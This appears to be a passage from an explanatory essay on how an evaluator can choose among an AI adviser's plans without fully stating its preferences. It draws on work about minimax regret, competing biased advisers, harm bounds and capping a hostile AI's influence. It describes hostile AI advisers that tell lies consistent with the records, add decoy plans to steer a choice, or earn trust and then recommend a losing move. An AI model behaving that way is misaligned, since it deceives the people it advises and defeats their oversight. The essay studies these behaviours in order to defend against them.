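Suppose the evaluator states that m is between 0.6 and 0.9. The range includes 0.8, so it doesn't settle the choice between P and R, but it limits how much expected utility a wrong choice can lose. A plan's regret is how much lower its expected utility is than that of the best plan for the evaluator's true m. The minimax regret rule picks the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

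| Plan | Expected utility if m = 0.6 | Expected utility if m = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| R | 0.83 | 0.845 | 0.025 |

The rule picks R. If the evaluator could give only the ordering, so that m might be anywhere from 0 to 1, the rule would still pick R, with a largest regret of 0.05. Stating the range here halves the largest regret without changing the choice.

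An adviser could exploit minimax regret by adding a plan to the list. Suppose the adviser wants P and adds T, which gives a middling result with probability 0.98 and otherwise a good one. T is worth 0.902 if m is 0.9 but only 0.608 if m is 0.6. R's largest regret rises to 0.057, because R now falls short of T when m is high, while P's stays at 0.05. The rule therefore switches from R to P, although it would never pick T itself. An evaluator who uses this rule should not let the adviser draw up the list of plans.

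### Advisers with different biases

An evaluator who cannot give even a range for its preferences may still know that its advisers are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition between such advisers can sometimes help a user almost as much as a single adviser whose goals exactly match the user's.

Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's utility. The theorems require that, for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and some constant c,

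|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In geometric terms, apart from a constant, the user's utility function lies within ε of the convex hull of the advisers' functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Nobody has to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each model's utility is the doctor's plus 0.3 for prescribing its sponsor's drug. The average of the three adds 0.1 to every drug, and a constant of −0.1 removes this, so ε is 0. If some patients would do best with rest, which no company sells, the average still adds 0.1 to every drug but adds nothing to rest. With equal weights, the best constant then leaves an ε of 0.05. No other weighting can cancel the bias towards drugs over rest, because all three models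 share it.

In the main model, each adviser commits to a way of answering questions, much as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user knows how each adviser behaves, talks to all of them and then acts. If an adviser who wanted exactly what the user wants could tell the user enough to find the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that ideal adviser.

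1. Any of the real advisers could switch to behaving as the ideal adviser would. The user would then take the best action, whichever adviser had switched.
2. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each of them values the present outcome at least as highly as the one that would follow a switch.
3. The same is therefore true of every weighted average of their utilities.
4. The user's utility is within ε of one of these averages, apart from the constant, so a switch could not raise it by more than 2ε.

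With an ε of 0.05, the doctor might lose up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This works only if the advisers take account of one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor benefits only from convictions and the defence only from acquittals, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the most it can include and still get an acquittal. The judge then gets 5/3 on average. In equilibrium, when each lawyer responds to the other, the judge learns the truth and gets 2.

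A variant lets the user try every adviser and then rely only on the best one. The 2ε guarantee still holds, even without assuming that an ideal adviser could lead the user to the best action. The user never has to write down a utility function, but must still apply it to judge which adviser was most useful.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of biased advisers' preferences comes close to a user's. In one test, a language model served as the user and judged 1,000 moral scenarios, and 100 reworded versions of its prompt served as the advisers. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single adviser. In a similar test with people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71 per cent, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. In small simulated games with up to six advisers, users always did at least as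 well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better.

The tests support the general idea more than the theorem's exact condition. They measured average error, but the theorem requires the gap to be small for every action and state, so one badly misjudged case could make ε large. Many advisers may be needed even if their errors are independent and average out to zero. With ten actions and ten states, by the paper's formula, 415 advisers are enough for a 95 per cent chance that ε is at most 0.1. The theorems also assume that the advisers find the equilibrium of a very complicated game and, in the main version, that the user draws the right conclusions from everything they say.

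### Forbidden harms

Some evaluators find it easier to specify which outcomes are unacceptable than to rank all possible outcomes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rejecting any action whose probability of causing a specified harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown because several theories of how the world works may fit the data.

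Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the true one. When some theories are more plausible than others, the researchers multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

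| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The ordinary estimate is the sum of the products, 0.102, so an evaluator with a limit of 15 per cent would allow the action. Under the cautious method, the evaluator would use theory 2's figure of 0.20 and reject the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the cautious figure is at least as high as the true probability if the system gave the correct theory some chance at the start. But the result does not give the number of observations needed, and if theory 3 were correct, 0.20 would still be far too low.

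A limit on harm is useful mainly for ruling plans out. If a bad result counts as harm, a limit of 12 per cent leaves only plan P. A limit of 18 per cent leaves P and R but doesn't determine which is better, and a limit of 5 per cent rules out all three plans, even if doing nothing would be worse. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If 100 independent actions each have a 1 per cent chance of harm, the chance of causing harm at least once is 63 per cent.

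This method doesn't require a precise definition of harm. People can describe the harm in ordinary language, and the system can treat the different interpretations as further uncertainty. But some process has to supply information about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave its design to future work. They mention that a language model could do the labelling, perhaps unreliably. Whoever designs that process is making a value judgment for the evaluator. The method also treats harm as a yes-or-no event, so a single category that covered both broken arms and deaths would give them equal weight. An agent might also find situations where harm has occurred but the record shows none.

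### A cap on the adviser's influence

An evaluator can also limit how much an adviser is able to change. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may want to help or hurt the evaluator. The evaluator decides which patients receive a risky treatment. It gains 1 for each treated patient who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. It therefore treats any group in which at least half the patients appear to need treatment.

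Past records show that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment. The evaluator gives the AI one new fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how many in each group need treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need it. A helpful AI reports this, and the evaluator gets 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This lie agrees with the records because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The evaluator therefore treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and gets −0.6 per patient on average.

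Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to choose facts that single out fewer patients. If the new fact singles out only 10 per cent of them, a hostile AI cannot get the other 90 per cent treated. To do so, it would have to claim that at least half of that group, or 45 per cent of all patients, need treatment, and the records contradict that. At worst, the evaluator treats 10 per cent of patients needlessly.

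With these records, the protection lasts until the fact picks out 20 per cent of people. If it picks out 25 per cent, a hostile AI can claim that everyone who needs treatment is among the other 75 per cent. People who need treatment would then make up 53 per cent of that group, so the evaluator would treat the whole group and could get as little as −0.45. The table shows the choices worth considering for an evaluator who weighs the best and worst cases by the chance that the AI is hostile.

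| Share of patients the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

The cap has to be tighter when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 52 per cent of a group need it, Fudenberg and Liang's intermediate option lets the AI single out only 4 per cent. A wary evaluator can therefore allow the AI the least influence in cases where the evaluator's own records are least helpful.

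Setting a cap still requires the evaluator to state how bad a needless treatment is. Suppose a needless treatment counts as a loss of 3 instead of 1. The evaluator then treats a group only if at least three quarters of its members appear to need it, so the lie about the larger group fails. But a hostile AI could still get the smaller group treated when none of its members needed it, for a result of −1.2. The evaluator should now give the AI that fact only if the chance of hostility is below 1/4.

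The model covers a single round of decisions and assumes that the evaluator's records are correct. It also assumes that the AI is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. A less extreme AI, such as one that slightly prefers more treatment, might tell different lies.

### When the evaluator has to say something in advance

Choosing between plans with different results always requires preferences, but the evaluator can often apply its preferences without stating them beforehand. Even if the evaluator leaves the choice to the adviser, it can grade the result afterwards, unless the result comes too late or the advice may have changed the evaluator.

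Evaluators who cannot reliably grade a result do not always have to state their preferences in advance. Airline passengers would not be alive to grade a fatal crash, but they do not need to tell the pilot that they want to land safely, because the pilot is on board too. An evaluator therefore has to state some preferences in advance if it lets the adviser choose, cannot reliably grade the result, and has no independent reason to think that the adviser wants the same thing. An AI system has no stake comparable to the pilot's unless its developers have managed to train one into it.

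How much the evaluator must state depends on how large a loss it will accept. P is best for some people and R for others, depending on whether m is above or below 0.8, but an evaluator who can tolerate a loss of 0.05 can choose R without finding out. Similarly, a list of what matters can omit some features if the adviser chooses among a few ordinary plans that all leave those features mostly unchanged. The omissions matter when the adviser can search widely enough to find plans that sacrifice those features.

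If the adviser may be hostile, the evaluator needs to know how much worse bad advice could make things. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one of N doors hides a prize and the others hide nothing. A player with no other information should follow the adviser whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow even an adviser that is 85 per cent likely to be hostile, because the worst it can do is send the player to an empty door, which the player would probably have chosen anyway.

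Even a complete statement of preferences would not make a hostile adviser safe. Miller and colleagues propose training two kinds of chess adviser, both much stronger than the player they advise. One is trained to help the player win and the other to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which kind it has. Everyone knows the player wants to win, but a hostile adviser can still recommend good moves until the player trusts it, then suggest a plausible move that loses.

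Whether a friendly adviser can prove that it is friendly depends on the game. Suppose the player must open two doors, with a large prize behind one, a small prize behind another and nothing behind the rest. A friendly adviser can name the door with the large prize first. A hostile one would never do that, because it could then deprive the player of only the small prize, so the player can trust the adviser about the second door. Now suppose one of the doors has a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the large prize does good. A friendly adviser can no longer earn the player's trust, because a hostile one would copy whatever it did, even giving away the large prize, for the chance to send the player into the trap.
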